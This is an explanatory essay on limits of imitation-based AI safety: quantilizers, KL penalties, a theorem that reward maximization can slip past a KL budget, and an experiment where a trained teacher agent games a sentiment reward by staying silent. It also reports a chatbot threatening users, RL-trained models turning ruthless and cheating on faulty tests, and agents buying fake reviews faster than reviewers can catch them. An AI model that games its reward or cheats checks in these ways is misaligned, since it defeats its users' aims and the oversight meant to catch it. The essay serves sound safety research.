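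MIRI hoped that the trusted distribution would also keep a quantilizer from handing its task to a maximizer. A planner that aims only for a good enough result might do this, because maximizing is an effective way to get one. A quantilizer would rarely do it if people rarely did. But people now delegate a lot of work to AI agents, so delegation might no longer be rare in a distribution based on what people do today.

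Even where the cap works, someone has to choose it, and a person in a hurry can set q to one in a million. In an interview with Byrnes in early 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, used a car analogy to make the similar point that however careful the driver is, other people can copy the engine without the driver.

### A price for leaving the imitator

Language-model developers more often use a KL penalty, which limits the average shift from the starting distribution but does not cap the probability of individual plans. The quantilizer with q at 1% has a KL divergence from human habit of 4.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and it can raise the probability of the harmful plan from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 38%.

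*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem: the starting distribution is only a model of people. Suppose a shop assistant would never hang up on a customer. An imitator that has heard a few thousand calls can't be certain of that, so it gives hanging up a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. A system that hangs up on 1 customer in 1,000 is then at zero distance from the imitator, but infinitely far from the assistant by the same measure.

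Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose all its data come from before 2030. One explanation is that people will keep behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes a certain reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second, though it gives it less weight because it is longer.

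The second explanation is longer than the first by the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new event and the target level of reward, plus a small constant for the search itself. If the difference is 30 bits, the second explanation has about a billionth of the weight of the first. After the event, a system trained to maximize the reward can switch to near-optimal behaviour for a one-time KL penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. That limit stays the same however long the behaviour lasts and however decent the people in the data were.

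More data barely helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation. Sampling from the imitator would produce the reward-maximizing behaviour only about one time in a billion. The risk arises when reinforcement learning for high reward makes that behaviour the usual one. The theorem shows that a KL limit would permit this, but not that training would produce it, because real training can reward only what the model tries.

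### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, a language model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the agent's starting distribution. Over a whole conversation, the agent could move at most 10 nats away from it in some runs and 20 in others.

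When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Since a conversation had a fixed length of 256 tokens, many silent exchanges produced a higher total reward than a few friendly ones. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit more of them in. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because after several empty lines Mixtral itself gave more empty lines a high probability.

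With 10 nats, the agent managed the same trick only part of the time. But 10 nats is still enough to make a behaviour normal if the base model shows it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. As judge, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85%.

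The experiment supports only part of the theory. As predicted, training amplified silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out. But the experiment doesn't support the theory's other claim, that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The harm was also mild. The result is still relevant to developers who rely on a KL penalty, because it indicates that the total KL divergence over a conversation matters more than the amount per token. In longer conversations, the agent was silent at least as often under the same total budget, even though that budget allowed less divergence per token.

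### Asking for help

The paper's remedy is to change the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had described one that keeps several plausible explanations of a person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 20%, 15% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

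This imitator never makes an action more probable than the person would if the true explanation is among those it keeps, which is very likely with suitable settings. A planner that stays near the imitator is then at least as near to the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time.

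Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, since it would have to keep track of a vast number of explanations. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) takes a related approach that works with ordinary models. Its algorithm draws an output from one of k models and tends to reject it unless even the models least likely to produce it give it a reasonable probability. After a set number of rejections, it returns nothing. Its safety guarantee is relative to the safest s models, so it offers little if all k learned the same bad habit from the same text.

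Both methods give up some ability in return for safety. Most experts would have given the unit distance proof a very low probability, and a planner that required their agreement would have stopped and asked for help. Cohen and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They aim for a planner that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and don't claim to know how to get the best possible performance safely.

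### Ordinary harm on an unusual scale

Even perfect imitation reproduces human misconduct. People lie to customers, rig tenders, flatter their bosses and plot against rivals, and they describe all of this in text. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out any of these. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved in an alarming and very human way when it threatened users and declared its love to a journalist. According to Byrnes, it had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, both of which are imitation, but no reinforcement learning.

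What counts as typical also depends on the prompt. Even if only 2.9% of restaurant owners would buy fake reviews, the share might be 60% among members of a forum where people sell them. A base model that imitates people well should answer a prompt written in that forum's style as its members would, even though the answer would be unusual among all owners.

Scale can make a tolerable human habit dangerous. If a million owners handed the problem to AI agents that matched human habits exactly, about 29,000 of the agents would buy 400 fake reviews each, or 11.6 million in total. The owners acting alone would probably buy fewer, because people often don't get round to what they propose, or lose their nerve. An agent that carries out its own suggestions doesn't have this gap between proposing and acting. It also works faster than the people whose job is to catch it, so a review site that can investigate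 ten suspicious campaigns a day would fall behind if agents raised the number from eight to eighty.

In the interview, Shapira argued that a lack of novelty doesn't make a system much safer, because it could do enormous damage with methods people already know. Byrnes treated this as a separate danger from the one he works on, and doubted that language models could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves. In July 2026, he also leaned against the idea that they could kill everyone at all, but less confidently.

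### Does reinforcement learning dilute decency?

Byrnes expects the decency that models learn from people to influence them less as they receive more RLVR. In the interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes cited as evidence early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which RLVR had made somewhat ruthless. As of July 2026, Byrnes still saw ruthless goal-seeking in language models often, but not always. Byrnes thinks RLVR accounts for only a small part of what these models can do, so the visible problems it already causes look like a bad sign for models that receive much more.

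Some evidence points the other way. Byrnes said that companies had largely worked out how to limit the damage. In one method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable in this instance, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. Shapira had once expected any capable agent to pursue its task without limit, but Claude Code could do a weekend's work in half an hour and then stop and wait for the next instruction. The agents of 2026 were not plainly more ruthless than o3, though they should have been if more RLVR always made conduct worse.

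Pleasant experiences with a coding assistant are weak evidence, however, because coding tasks usually have an honest solution that works. The owner's demand for a rating of 4.9 by Friday would be a better test, because honest plans would almost never meet it. A model that chooses plans mainly by their chance of success would then be more likely to cheat.

One of Byrnes's readers passed on a summary of research which found that later training changes a model rather little overall, and that the trained model's predictions on ordinary text stay close to the base model's. This doesn't rule out dilution, because the silent teacher also stayed within a small KL budget. A model can predict novels and news articles just as before and still behave quite differently in the few situations where its training offered a large reward.

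A model could also become more ruthless while drawing only on what people wrote. Another reader noted that pretraining data include the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens, and that reinforcement learning could blend and exaggerate this material in ways that increase reward. Byrnes found this view reasonable.

Researchers could measure dilution directly by training copies of one base model with increasing amounts of RLVR and then giving them tasks like the Friday deadline. Some copies would practise only on problems where cheating is impossible, and others on problems with faulty tests. If even the first group cheated more with more training, Byrnes's claim would have strong support. If only the second group did, the faulty tests would be the main cause, and better verifiers might preserve much of what the models had learned from people.
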